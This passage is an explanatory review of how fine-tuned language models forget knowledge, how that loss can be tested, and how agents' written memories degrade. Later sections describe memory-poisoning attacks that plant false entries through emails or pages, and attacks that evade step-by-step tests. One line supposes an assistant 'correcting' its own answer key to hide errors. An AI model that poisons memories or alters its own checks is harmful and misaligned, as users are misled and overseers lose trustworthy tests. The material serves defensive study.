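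| Invented people | 400 | 38%, 70% | 90%, 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73%, 88% | 46%, 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55%, 79% | 100%, 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect on the old facts. The model recalls much less of the new knowledge after the edit, but the edit does more than return it to an earlier point in training. The edited model knew 66% of the product facts and recalled 79% of the old facts, whereas the unedited model recalled 72% of the old facts at the point in training when it knew 66% of the product facts.

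Without the edit, the model recovered old facts only in the run with invented people. In the product run, recall of old facts kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name gives some clue to its type of manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training never removes it. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of facts differed in other ways. Still, boiler manuals resemble the product facts more than the random facts about people, so the heating firm should not count on the model recovering the K20's pressure without the edit. The edit also requires a copy of the weights from before the update, and a developer who has that copy could query the old model instead.

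Image-and-text models can also lose skills and then partly regain them. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), training on a counting task made models more likely to produce numbers on unrelated material, and their other skills got worse. Training on the next task reduced this bias and restored some of the lost performance.

### How long hidden knowledge lasts

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, also found a fast loss followed by a slow one. They trained models on an invented grammar, then on data that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences with the missing rules, but they could still interpret those rules in a text for orders of magnitude more training steps.

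The researchers attribute the slow loss to random variation between batches of training data. Over t steps of size η, a steady push moves a weight a distance proportional to ηt. Random pushes partly cancel, so they move it by about η√t. Halving the step size should double the time before a model stops using the old rules, but quadruple the time before it stops understanding them. Tests with three step sizes fitted this pattern.

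They saw the same order of events in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. French vanished from the model's output well before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after about that point. The model recovered French at once if French returned to the training data before then, but relearned it much less well if French returned later. Loss of access can thus turn into erasure if training continues, so the loss is easier to repair if a developer finds it early.

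### Tests that may supply what they look for

A tester can rephrase a question, read the model's internal activity, or retrain the model and time how fast it relearns. Each of these methods can add knowledge to the model or the test.

A rephrased question can contain the answer or make it easy to guess. For example, a model that agrees with everything will say yes to "Is the K20's pressure 1.5 bar?" Asking a model that never learned the fact controls for this. O'Neill and colleagues did this before training Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one after another. The original model got 4% of the questions right under lenient marking, so the questions revealed little about the answers. After training that repeated a single statement of each fact, the final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about earlier facts.

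In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact, yet the log probability it gave to a sentence stating the fact kept a median of 69% of its gain from the original training. More than two-thirds of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a later fact, as would be expected if the model had shifted towards new answers. O'Neill and colleagues call this evidence of lost access indirect because it relies on one sentence per fact. Familiarity with an invented name or a sentence pattern could also explain part of the gain, and a comparison with a false version of the same sentence would help to separate familiarity from knowledge of the fact. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) found a simpler explanation for some apparent losses. Most recall failures after fine-tuning involved the wrong format or too many words, and few simply gave the wrong name.

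A tester can read a network's internal activity by keeping its weights fixed and training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the old answers from that activity. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports a related test on a network whose accuracy on its first task had dropped from 54.8% to zero. A new output layer, trained on data from that task, raised accuracy to 41.5%. Some of that gain may be new learning, because a network trained on other animals may already respond differently to cats and dogs without having been taught either.

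*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examined image networks altered to forget one class of picture. Several networks scored zero on that class, yet probes of their internal activity still identified 70–83% of its pictures. In a control network retrained without the class, the activity did not separate the class in this way, so general visual features could not explain the probes' success.

When testing for individual facts, researchers can hold some answers back, as Zheng and colleagues did. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained decoders on the internal activity of language models that had undergone deliberate forgetting, using some of the "forgotten" answers for training and others for scoring. If the training answers don't reveal the held-back ones, any held-back answer a decoder gets right must come from the model. The study concluded that current methods mainly suppress such knowledge at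 the output.

A successful probe does not show that the model can use the information. In *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026), one version of Llama-3.2-1B was 23.8% accurate with its own output layer. Replacing that layer with one from a better-protected version raised accuracy to 61.8%, but the protected version itself reached 80.4%. The damage was therefore partly in the output layer and partly deeper in the network.

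Relearning speed is the oldest of these tests. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus described how people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. Because the test supplies the answer, fast relearning is evidence of surviving knowledge only if a learner that never knew the answer takes longer. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made this comparison with invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Some versions of a model learned the fact, some saw the name and the answer separately, and some learned a wrong answer. All then trained on the same new facts before training on the true one.

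Versions that had known the fact relearned it faster than those that had seen its parts separately. Learning a wrong answer gave no advantage, so practice with the question does not seem to explain the result. The advantage was about 0.7 of a training step, or 18% of the training steps needed to teach a new fact. The models had only partly forgotten the facts, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for what they could still recall. An average advantage this small, measured over 192 facts, cannot show whether a particular fact survived.

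A model may also relearn faster because it has kept something more basic than the lost knowledge. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them to another. After a switch from German to French, German accuracy fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% the model scored on scrambled audio. The model later relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than one trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer than one that had switched from English to French. But the surviving traces were mainly in the lowest layers, which process sound before it is sorted into speech sounds. Replacing those layers removed much of the advantage, which suggests that the model had mostly kept some ability to process the sound of German, and much less of the language itself.

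### What one self-test can show

If the heating assistant tests itself partway through the June update and gets the K20 wrong, the error may be a false alarm. Palit and colleagues' second network would have failed a test on 47% of group A's facts at step 30, but it could answer most of those again later.

A correct answer after the recovery can make a fact seem more secure than it is. Recall of A rose because the shared shift was shrinking, but the fact-specific changes that damaged individual facts kept growing, apart from a brief pause near the lowest point of recall. Some facts had been permanently lost by then, and others may have survived by a smaller margin. An assistant that tests itself only before and after the update could miss both the collapse and the damage that continued during the recovery.

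The more informative measurements all use something outside the updated weights, such as earlier scores, an old copy of the model, or a model that never learned the fact. The assistant can rephrase the question without any of these, but if one wording produces "1.5 bar" and another "1.9 bar", it cannot tell from its June weights which is right.

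## How can lost knowledge be detected by testing?

Developers usually look for forgetting by giving a model the same test before and after an update and comparing the scores. The scores can match even when the model has lost knowledge. If the heating assistant scored 80% on the same thousand boiler questions in May and June, it might have forgotten fifty answers and learned fifty others. The new answers would not help a customer who needs one of the forgotten ones, such as the K20's pressure.

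Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare the two sets of answers question by question. They count the answers that went from right to wrong and, separately, those that went from wrong to right:

lost = questions right before and wrong after / all questions

gained = questions wrong before and right after / all questions

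A model's average test score can hide large losses of knowledge when gains of similar size offset them. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on medical questions, and its average score on four other tests rose by 0.05 percentage points. On those tests, 3.56% of its answers had changed from right to wrong, and 3.61% from wrong to right.

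### Lucky guesses

Many tests are multiple choice, so some of these changes are luck. A model may guess an answer correctly in May and guess wrongly in June without having known it either time. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. Random picks are wrong k − 1 times for every time they are right. If a₁ is the share of questions answered correctly before the update, the share answered correctly by luck is (1 − a₁)/(k − 1). They multiply this by the share of wrong answers after the update, 1 − a₂:

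chance losses = (1 − a₁)/(k − 1) · (1 − a₂)

corrected loss = lost − chance losses

If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions with four options each. It gets 800 right in May and 750 in June, having lost 120 answers and gained 70. The score falls by 5 points, but the loss is 12%. Chance losses come to (0.20/3) × 0.25, or 1.7%, which leaves a corrected loss of 10.3%. The same subtraction reduces the gain from 7% to 5.3%. (Harmon and colleagues illustrate the method with a fall from 80% to 70% and put the corrected loss at about 6%, but their formula gives 8%.)

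The formula can report a loss even when a model has forgotten nothing. Suppose a model scores 80% on both tests because it has learned the answers to 73.3% of the questions and guesses afresh at the other 26.7%. The probability of guessing a question right and then wrong is 1/4 × 3/4, so 5% of all the questions will look lost. The formula removes only 1.3%, leaving an apparent loss of 3.7%, because it applies the model's overall error rate of 20% to guessed questions, where the error rate is 75%. A small corrected loss is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. Giving the unchanged May model the test twice would measure this noise directly.

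The result also depends on how the model guesses. If it can always rule out two of the four options, it is guessing between two, and the corrected loss in the 1,000-question example falls to 7%. If it makes the same guess both times, luck causes no losses and the corrected loss is the full 12%. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) notes that a correction for guessing assumes guesses are balanced between the answers. A model that chooses A whenever it is unsure breaks this assumption. If an update makes it choose C instead, it will miss every question it had got right only by choosing A, although its knowledge hasn't changed.

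Even a perfect correction would only estimate how many of the 120 lost answers were lucky guesses, not which ones. To find out whether the answer about the K20's pressure was one of them, a tester could ask the question several times with the options in a different order each time, or ask it as an open question.

### Losses in published models

Harmon and colleagues applied their method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, comparing each trained model with the one it started from. The table shows selected overall results after correction.

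| Further training | Model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Large amounts of computer code | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Reasoning, small dataset | LIMO 32B | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Mathematics, large dataset | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning across many sites | INTELLECT-2 32B | 1.3% | 1.4% |

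Harmon and colleagues call a loss below 10% low and one above 20% high. Most of the models had low or moderate losses, and larger models generally lost less. The results varied more by subject. After instruction training, Qwen2.5 7B lost only 4.2% of its answers in mathematics, where it gained 19%, but lost 16.5% in a group labelled "culture". That group contains only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, so its result is weak evidence about culture in general.

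INTELLECT-2 barely changed in training, so it provides a rough check on the guessing assumption. By the formula, it didn't know roughly 21% of the answers. If it had made a fresh guess at each one on four-option questions, about 3% of its answers would still have looked lost after correction. Harmon and colleagues found less than half that, so real models apparently repeat many of their guesses.

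Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting after reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found a difference in a controlled comparison. Harmon and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about the training method because they compared finished models whose training data differed in content and amount.

Some of the measured losses came from the format of the answer. Models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a program, where the marking software could not find it. Others gave a number when the test required a letter. When Harmon and colleagues added a few worked examples to the prompt to show the format, the code models appeared to forget much less. A lost answer may therefore reflect loss of access, or only a change of style. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also reports that commonsense scores fell by 3 points in all 12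 versions of the models fine-tuned to reason in Greek, but a proper control showed that forgetting was not the cause.

### Losses that are not facts

An update can also damage abilities that a test of facts doesn't measure. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) combined 28 existing benchmarks to measure what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it carries out instructions. They tested seven models from three families after further training on legal or medical material. After legal training, a Qwen model with 80 billion weights scored 0.4% higher on a general-knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests, a drop that English-only testing would have missed.

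The models' behaviour also changed. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, Gemma models became much more likely to refuse incomplete requests, and their compliance score fell by 54.9%. Llama models scored 16.6% lower on keeping track of earlier turns in a conversation. In all three families, citations pointed to the right source less often. Under matched training conditions, preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, caused an average loss of under 3%, compared with 12.7% for supervised fine-tuning.

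Whether all of these changes are losses depends on what the model is for. Gemma's answers became 39% less wordy, which might annoy a customer who wants an explanation but please a technician who needs a quick answer. Thede and colleagues accept that some changes are trade-offs. A test of factual knowledge can use a manual entry as its reference, but a test of behaviour needs someone to decide what the assistant should do and write that down before the update.

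Language models score 14 of CapTrack's 52 measures. In a comparison of ten such judges, their estimates of change typically differed by about 1 percentage point, far less than the largest effects. The suite's main limitation for detecting lost knowledge is that it compares average scores, so it can miss gains and losses that cancel out. A developer could still use its tests but compare the answers one by one.

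### Following a fact through many updates

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetBench*, track individual facts through a long series of changes. They use knowledge editing, which inserts a chosen fact by altering the weights directly. One edit might change a model's answer to "How old is Donald Rodriguez?" from 79 to 22. Gu and colleagues make up to 500 edits in a row and, after every ten, ask again about all the earlier ones. They then calculate

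F(Δ) = share of correct answers about facts edited Δ edits ago

and define the half-life as the number of later edits at which F first falls to half its starting value.

With the AlphaEdit editing method, the half-life for isolated personal facts was 39 edits in Llama-3 8B and 452 in Qwen-2.5 7B. In DeepSeek-R1 7B, it was longer than the whole series of edits, and the model answered 97.9% of questions about earlier edits correctly. But its accuracy fell by 93 percentage points when the researchers reworded the questions, because the edits had mostly tied each answer to one exact sentence. A self-test that reused that sentence would have given the model a nearly perfect score on facts it could hardly use.

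Another of the benchmark's measures, the share of correct answers that are still correct at the next test, can mislead in a similar way. Qwen-2.5 scored 0.986 on this measure when edited with MEMIT, an older method, but answered only 5.9% of the questions about earlier edits correctly. The few facts it got right were stable, and the measure excludes facts it never got right. Stability scores should therefore be reported with the overall number of correct answers.

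The half-lives apply to direct edits, which differ from the heating firm's monthly training, so the developer cannot use them to schedule tests. The developer can still use the method, asking the assistant the same probe questions in several wordings after each update to see which month a fact disappeared and whether it later came back.

### How many questions are enough?

A large model holds too many facts for anyone to test them all. Suppose an update removes a fraction f of them, and a tester asks about m facts chosen at random. If every lost fact produces a wrong answer and every surviving one a right answer, the probability that the model passes the whole test is

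P(no failures) = (1 − f)^m

For a 95% chance of at least one failure, the number of questions m must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), where f is the fraction of facts lost. This is roughly 3/f when f is small. A test therefore needs 29 questions for a 10% loss, 299 for a 1% loss and 2,995 for a 0.1% loss. The total number of facts makes almost no difference when the sample is small and the body of knowledge is large, so about 300 questions are enough for a 1% loss whether the model knows a hundred thousand facts or a billion.

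Random testing works much less well if the model has lost a single fact out of a million. A test of m different questions has an m/1,000,000 chance of including that fact, so a 95% chance of finding the loss takes 950,000 questions. Random testing can rule out widespread damage with few questions, but it can't show that the K20's pressure has survived. A fact that matters to the firm needs its own probe question.

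Real tests also need more questions than the formula gives. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model will guess a quarter of its lost facts correctly, which raises the requirement for detecting a 1% loss from 299 questions to 398. Unstable answers raise it further. If the unchanged May model gets 2% of its known facts wrong on a second attempt, a single failure after the update doesn't show that a fact was lost, and the tester has to detect a rise in the error rate from about 2% to 3%. Detecting that rise with 95% probability, while limiting false alarms to 5%, takes roughly 2,600 questions. Turning off the randomness in how the model chooses its words removes much of this instability.

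A tester is more likely to find lost knowledge by asking about the facts most at risk. Han and colleagues' count of words missing from the new training data can help identify these, since old boiler names that never appear in the June manuals are at greater risk. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, looked for fragile items in image classifiers by recording which pictures the network got right after each pass through the training data. The pictures that a network learned and then lost were partly the same from run to run, with rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 (1 would mean an identical order). Errors early in one run also predicted losses in another, but more weakly, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.43.

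These correlations are too low to identify every fragile item, and agreement was lower between different types of network than between runs of the same type. A list of fragile items from one model may therefore not apply to its replacement. Daga and Ramu studied fluctuations within a single training run, not damage from a later task. Targeted questions are best used alongside random ones, because the formula applies only to a random sample.

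### What an agent has to keep

To test itself after the June update, the heating assistant needs a list of questions, the correct answers and a record of which ones it got right in May. It also needs the original prompts and settings, because a change in format can cause wrong answers that look like forgetting. Neither June's training nor the assistant itself must be able to change any of this, because the assistant might "correct" the answer key to match a new mistake. A read-only file is enough, and 300 short questions and answers take up less than 100 kilobytes.

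Comparing the assistant's answers with the May results shows which have changed, and comparing them with the answer key shows which are wrong. But the key can become outdated. If the manufacturer revises the recommended pressure to 1.6 bar and the assistant learns this from the June manuals, the old key will mark the right answer wrong. Someone then has to correct the key using the manual, because the old answers and new weights are not evidence of the correct pressure.

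A fixed list covers only what somebody thought to include. If the assistant instead writes a fresh test after each update, the June model will tend to write questions about what it can still produce. Suppose that 1% of the questions the May model writes are about old boilers, and that the update cuts this to 0.01%. A May test of 300 questions would contain about three on old boilers, while a June test of the same length would have a 3% chance of containing any. The formula for random samples doesn't apply to the June test because its questions aren't drawn from the old body of knowledge. The June model would also write its own answer key, which might contain the same errors as its answers.

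A frozen copy of the May model avoids both problems. After the update, when the developer knows what the new manuals covered, it can still write questions about old boilers. It also supplies the May answers and the probability it gave to each, so a tester may notice that the probability of a correct answer has dropped before the new model starts getting the question wrong.

The copy takes far more storage and computation than a list of questions. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, and every new question has to run through two models. The copy can also be wrong, so the developer still has to check any disagreement against the manual. If the copy mentions the K20 in only one question out of a hundred thousand, an automatically written test will probably miss it.

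Cho and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model to write questions and answers for replay. They supplied descriptions of four old tasks and, in one experiment, let the model choose two to rehearse. When the largest model, with 4 billion weights, received information about the coming update before choosing, it kept 95.7% of its previously correct answers on other tasks, compared with 92.9% after a random choice. The two smaller models gained nothing from choosing. Because the experiment concerned what to rehearse, it is indirect evidence that a model might help to select probe questions.

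### Training to the test

A probe question loses its value once it influences training. If the developer adds all 300 probes to the June training data, the assistant may answer every one correctly while forgetting thousands of other facts. Passing the test then reveals almost nothing about those other facts, because the probes are no longer a representative sample of what the assistant knows.

Cho and colleagues tested whether replay protects more than the replayed tasks by reserving four tasks that they did not use to choose or write the replay examples. They then trained the 4-billion-weight model on a new classification task. Without replay, its average accuracy on the reserved tasks fell by 4.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points when they replayed one old task, but rose by 1.1 points when they replayed all four of the supplied tasks. A developer who replayed one task and then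 tested only that task could have missed nearly all of the damage to other tasks.

Probes can also influence an update without entering the training data, if the developer uses them to choose which version to release. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the June update, each of which loses a different 1% of the assistant's facts. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 probes, but the chance that at least one passes is 63%. If the developer releases a version that passes, it will have a perfect score despite having lost 1% of the facts.

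At the heating firm, test questions can leak into the training data by a less obvious route, because the developer trains the assistant on recent job reports. If the assistant records its self-tests in those reports, the questions and answers will be in the next month's training data. The developer can filter them out, and can also store a second set of questions where neither the assistant nor the training process can read them. The developer can use that set for only one decision. If the result leads the developer to change the update, testing the revised version requires new questions, which the frozen May copy can write, with answers taken from the manuals.

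## How do the written memories of AI agents go wrong, and do agents notice?

The heating assistant also relies on its notes file, which tests of its weights don't cover. Suppose Mrs Okafor's son phones in August and says, "I think Mum's new boiler is under warranty until next spring, but she has the papers." His remark contains a claim, a source, a date and some doubt, but by the time a technician asks about the warranty, the assistant may have kept only the claim.

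### From a phone call to an answer

First, a language model extracts facts worth storing. Under the extraction prompt in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), each fact must make sense on its own, so "Melanie: I like art" has to become "Melanie likes art". This is harmless when people describe their own tastes, but it could turn the son's guess into "Mrs Okafor's boiler is under warranty until spring". The prompt does protect dates by requiring the model to replace relative phrases like "next week" with absolute ones. Without that rule, "next spring" would mean a later year each time the year changed. The prompt in *ContextFact* (2026) also forbids turning a possibility into a certainty.

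In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, a second-hand remark that someone called Alice had become an administrator. Both stored it as an established fact in all ten trials. A store that kept the speaker's exact words never did.

The assistant later has to shorten its notes, and words like "probably" are easy to cut. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with the source and degree of certainty in brackets and the other with them in labelled fields. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fit eight notes into 25 words, it stored 28% of the bracketed claims as plain fact, compared with 11% of the labelled ones. It dropped roughly half the claims in either form. Labels also helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, but lengthening the bracketed text helped neither model.

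The next step is merging. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) prompts a model to compare a new fact with similar stored ones and decide whether to add it, update an old entry or do nothing. If a technician reads the warranty papers and reports the same date, the model may treat the report as a repeat and do nothing, so the assistant keeps the son's guess and loses the better source.

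The system usually retrieves notes that are similar in meaning to the question. As *PACMI* points out, an outdated note can still be highly relevant by that measure. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system, by asking directly whether an old belief still held. The newer evidence was among the top 20 results in 77.5% of cases but came first in only 5.2%, while the old evidence came first in 88.2%.

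Finally, the model has to decide how far to trust what it retrieves, and the wording seems to matter more than the source. Kwon gave five models the false statement that Alice was an administrator and asked them to rule on 72 access requests. When the statement had no hedge, all five wrongly granted 81% of the requests, with or without a forged label from the official record. When it became "Alice is probably an admin", the share fell to between 0% and 40%. The scenarios were small and hand-built, but they suggest that dropping a word like "probably" can change what an agent does.

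### How many notes do harm?

Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, measured how much of the knowledge that agents store makes them worse at later tasks. They tested four systems: Mem0, ACE, which keeps a playbook, and Trace2Skill and SkillOpt, which turn past work into reusable instructions. They froze each system's notes partway through a series of tasks, split them into single claims and removed one claim at a time. The effect of claim a is

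Δ(a) = average of (score with all the notes − score without a)

over the later tasks in which the agent would have seen the claim. They repeated each comparison five times and called a claim harmful only if the 95% confidence interval for Δ(a) lay entirely below zero.

Across three series of tasks, the share of claims that were harmful was 12–13% for Mem0, 19–23% for ACE, 26–28% for SkillOpt and 26–33% for Trace2Skill. By chance alone, the method would label only about 2.5% of neutral claims as harmful. It can also miss harm when two notes contain the same mistake, because removing one leaves the other in place. Some of the harmful claims relied on information the agent no longer had, some did not fit the later tasks, and others were out of date. All these results come from agents using one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

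Huang and Ma's remedy, RIKA, separates storing a claim from letting the agent use it. If feedback from a task directly establishes a claim, the agent can use it at once. A generalisation has to wait for support from later tasks. After each batch of tasks, RIKA updates a running count:

new count = old count + supporting cases − opposing cases

A directly established claim needs a count of 1 before it can be used, and a generalisation needs 3. In the heating firm's notes, "Mrs Okafor's boiler showed 1.4 bar on 3 September" could be used once the gauge reading was recorded, but "New boilers lose pressure in their first month" would have to wait for more cases. RIKA withdraws a claim if its count falls below the threshold, and deletes it if the count stays there for three batches in a row.

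The harmful share was 3.7–6.2% with RIKA, and rose to 16.3–22.1% when the researchers let every claim into use immediately. RIKA had the highest overall score with each of the four models they tried, although it scored highest in only 14 of the 24 combinations of model and task series. With GPT-5.4, it scored 0.232 on a normalised scale. The next-best method, which showed the agent its raw past records, scored 0.183.

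RIKA works best where later tasks keep producing evidence. Many queries can confirm a rule about a database, but perhaps no later job will confirm which day Mrs Okafor has dialysis. A long record of support can also delay a correction. If a generalisation has a count of 10, it takes eight opposing cases before its count drops below 3, even if the generalisation stopped being true before the first of them.

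### Rewriting the same notes

RIKA rebuilds its file from the admitted claims after each batch instead of editing the previous file. Huang and Ma chose this design because of evidence that consolidation, in which a model repeatedly merges its experience into general lessons, can make good notes worse.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues chose 19 abstract puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After repeated rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19. Bad luck does not explain the drop, because in a larger set of 33 puzzles, the model solved every puzzle at least once in ten attempts without memory, but only 20 of them after ten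 rounds of consolidating its lessons.

The researchers then varied what the model could do to its notes.

| How the model kept its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons only, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Added lessons only, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

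Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. But in these figures, allowing only the addition of lessons gained about 7 points, and hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from early mistakes that influence later notes.

In some cases the model combined experiences that did not belong together. In others it dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, as if the heating assistant had shortened "On a K20, close the valve first" to "Close the valve first". The shortened version looks like a useful general rule, and nothing in it shows that a condition is missing.

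More capable models also had this problem when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, still above the 40% it scored without memory. An agent may therefore benefit from its notes even while they are getting worse.

### Outdated and conflicting notes

An agent may also have to work out that a note is out of date without being told. If Mrs Okafor mentions that her new boiler is quieter than the old one, the assistant should infer that its K20 note no longer applies. In Chao and colleagues' tests of such inferences, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. When the new evidence concerned the same fact as the old belief, the model was right 92% of the time if asked directly whether the belief still held, but only 30% of the time if the question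 assumed that it did. A model can apparently recognise that a note is out of date and still act on it.

When new evidence arrived, LightMem retrieved the matching old entry from its memory in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those entries for an update. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that responds to new evidence by checking whether each related entry is still current. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. Accuracy was lower, at 32% and 43% on the two types of conflict, when the agent had to use the new information without a prompt to reconsider the old.

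No system can make this correction if the evidence never reaches it. In Kwon's tests, mem0 and LangMem both updated Alice's status when her loss of administrator rights came up in the same conversation. When the change happened outside that conversation, both kept the old status, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

An agent that follows a bad note may also struggle to recover. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) gave agents conflicting notes from memory as they worked on websites. Agents that followed these notes at the first step succeeded in 17–31% of tasks, compared with 23–49% for the same tasks without memory. Some runs of two Qwen models left the path the model had taken without memory. By step 14, 7–15% of those with conflicting notes had returned to it, compared with 27–42% of those with helpful notes.

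### Altering notes in mid-task

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, looked at whether an agent notices when someone changes its notes while it is working. In their system, CORAL, an agent researches questions on the web and saves its plan and the facts it has verified to a memory store. If the conversation becomes too cluttered, the agent can clear it and continue with only its instructions, the question and the store.

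The researchers took otherwise successful attempts at GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, and altered entries in the store by hand at different points. When they changed the plan just after the agent had written it, the agent accepted the altered plan without objection and followed it to the end. Zhu and colleagues explain that the agent had not yet gathered any evidence to check the plan against. But saving a plan does not clear the conversation, so the agent's request to save the original plan should still have been there. If so, the agent could have compared the altered plan with the original but did not.

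In other runs, they altered a fact several steps after the agent had verified it. The search results and web pages supporting the fact were still in the conversation, so the agent often noticed the change, but not always.

When Zhu and colleagues altered a fact that the agent had saved before clearing the conversation, the agent never recovered. Clearing had removed the supporting evidence, so the altered fact was the only version left. More reasoning could not expose the change, because it would start from the same altered fact. The researchers call this kind of change undetectable in principle, which is true if the agent uses only what it has kept. A new web search might still reveal the error, but the agent would need a reason to run one and some idea of where to look.

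In this qualitative test, Zhu and colleagues describe the failures they saw but don't report the number of alterations or the detection rates, so "often" and "never" may each be based on a few cases. The test is better evidence of why detection fails than of how frequently it fails.

Clearing the conversation less often would keep more evidence available. CORAL's agent learned to do this in training, going from 4.3 clearings per task to about one every five tasks on average. The heating assistant cannot do this because it begins every job with a new conversation. Each morning it has its notes but not the phone calls they came from, just as the CORAL agent has only its notes after clearing.

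### Memory poisoning

In memory poisoning, someone deliberately gets a false or harmful entry into an agent's memory so that the agent will rely on it later. The attacker may not need access to the memory store, because an agent takes notes on the emails, web pages and documents it reads, and the attacker can plant the content in one of those. The agent then adds the entry itself by its normal procedure, so comparing the file with a backup and a list of the agent's own edits would not reveal anything wrong.

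Attacks that plant false memories in AI agents can often succeed in tests. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) reports that researchers tried 56 cases. An attack succeeded if the false entry was stored in memory, the agent's reply didn't mention it, and it influenced a later answer. This happened in 87.5% of runs with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, using GPT-5.4 in the background, and in 71.4% of runs with an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

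These rates apply only once the harmful message has reached an inbox that the agent reads. The tests left out spam filters and sender checks, and the attacks generally succeeded less often when the user could see the agent's reply. One dataset in *Hidden in Memory* (2026) starts even later, with the harmful entry already in the memory file, so it can be used to test what an agent does with such an entry but not how easily an attacker could put it there. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports similar doubts about the idealised conditions in tests of an earlier attack, MINJA.

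*MemoryDojo* (2026) includes more of the process by passing each completed session through one of five real memory systems, which can extract, rewrite or merge the information as usual. The store can start empty or with earlier conversations in it. This choice could affect the results, because a false entry added to an empty store has no genuine notes to compete with.

University of Calgary researchers simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks to study how attacks develop over time. One of them describes the work in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Those that waited for a trigger or changed the agent's behaviour gradually could escape tests that judged each step separately. To detect them, as with drift that no attacker caused, a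 tester has to compare the agent's present state with a much earlier one. Because the attacks were simulated, their number does not show how common such attacks are.

Little is known about the real-world use of memory poisoning. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, reported an industry analyst's view in November that attackers were not yet using the technique broadly. This is one person's opinion, and victims may not notice a successful attack and so may not report it.

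### What each defence catches

Provenance can show that a note rests on weak evidence. The assistant could see from the label "son, by phone, 12 August, unsure" that nobody had checked the warranty. If a source later proves wrong, provenance also helps a system such as *PACMI* find the other notes that depend on it. But a source can be wrong even when its label is accurate, and the label does not show that the boiler has since changed. The label may also be false. Models followed the forged official record in Kwon's test, so the surrounding application should write the label, not the agent or the text it is reading.

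Comparing summaries with the raw records can reveal drift, lost hedges and invented details, but models can do this badly. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested models on 391 stored memories, 313 of them supported by the source conversations. With the paper's most detailed check, a Qwen model still accepted about 60 of the 78 unsupported memories and rejected about 29 of the supported ones.

*FACTWASH* (2026) relies mainly on fixed rules to look for missing attributions and strengthened claims. If it cannot match a note to its source, it marks the note as uncheckable instead of passing it. Kwon reports that such checks find only about half of the lost hedges and attributions. Comparing notes with raw records also cannot reveal that a caller lied or that the facts have since changed. An intruder who can edit both the record and the summary can make them agree without being detected, unless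 the firm keeps a fingerprint of the original elsewhere.

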